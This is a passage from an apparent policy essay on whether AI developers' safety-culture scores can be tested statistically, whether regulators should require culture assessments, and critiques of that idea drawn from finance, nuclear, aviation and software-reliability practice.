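There are too few AI developers to test reliably whether culture scores predict later outcomes. With 12 developers, the correlation between the two would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and with only the five leaders it would have to reach 0.88, close to a perfect correlation. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of all 12 would have about a 15 per cent chance of detecting it, half the chance that the BSB had with 25 firms.

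Rare events make this worse. Suppose a survey divides the 12 developers into six with low scores and six with high scores, and three later break a serious commitment. Even if all three came from the low-scoring half, chance alone would produce that result about 9 per cent of the time. A fourth case from the same half would lower the figure to 3 per cent. But if each developer had a one-in-ten chance of a serious breach in any year, four cases would take more than three years on average to occur, and they would be unlikely to all come from the low-scoring half.

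By then the companies surveyed would have changed. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October 2026, so a yearly culture score would cover several generations of technology. Developers also differ in size, products and openness, and those with the most known incidents may be the ones that look hardest for them and disclose the most.

Researchers would do better to compare teams within a company, and to use smaller events that happen often. A large developer with 40 teams could survey them, then count missed safety reviews, unreported test failures and near misses over the following year. A correlation of about 0.31 would be statistically significant, provided the teams were reasonably independent of one another. The study could show fairly soon whether a culture score predicts carelessness, and a score that didn't would be hard to defend.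 It would not show whether the score predicts a catastrophe.

### Whether to require culture assessments

Some researchers want to make culture part of the conditions for building dangerous systems. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that developers should have to prove to a regulator that their activities keep specified risks below an agreed level. Most of the proof would be technical, but a developer might also have to provide evidence of its safety culture or score highly enough on an independent assessment.

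Their model is the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of experts to plants to observe the work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine past decisions. This combines what the BSB and DNB did separately. A legal requirement would solve two of the problems with voluntary programmes, because developers could not refuse an assessment or drop out after a bad one.

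A pass mark is harder to justify. DNB and the FCA, with far more experience of their industry, both declined to say what the right culture was. One of the paper's illustrative thresholds requires the risk from AI-enabled biological weapons to stay below one in 100,000, and nobody knows how to convert a survey score into a change in such a risk. A pass mark would also distort the results, because staff who knew that a low score could block a release and lower the value of their shares would have a strong reason to answer favourably. A regulator could avoid much of this by requiring developers to take part in a common assessment and discuss the results, without making approval depend on the score.

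Kroll and colleagues dispute that a company can install a safety culture. Under the heading "Culture is not an operating system", they argue that culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power, and that its parts do not reduce risk by a predictable amount. A good culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the plane turns back also depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept the cost.

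Kroll and colleagues' clearest example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned repeatedly that a launch in cold weather was dangerous, but the launch went ahead because of pressure on their employer and on NASA. Kroll and colleagues also doubt that appointing an official critic, as DNB recommends to boards, helps much, because experiments have found that a devil's advocate has limited influence when the others know it is a role. They also warn of symbolic compliance, in which a company produces documents and procedures that make it look safe but don't change its decisions.

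Their evidence comes largely from disasters, so it has the same weakness as the root-cause analyses of banking scandals. The argument counts against treating a good score as a safeguard, and so it is a stronger objection to setting a pass mark than to running a survey. It does not count against measuring culture to find out where people are afraid to speak.

In the software industry, engineers who keep large internet services running agree with management in advance how much failure is acceptable. Once a service exceeds that limit, new features have to wait. Managers can usually overrule this, but the company deliberately makes doing so difficult and requires a written review afterwards. This works partly because outages lose money, whereas a safety concern may conflict with a company's commercial interests for years. An AI developer could still agree in advance which kinds of concern will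 delay a release. Its evaluators could then check the records to see whether the release was delayed and, if it wasn't, who overruled the delay.
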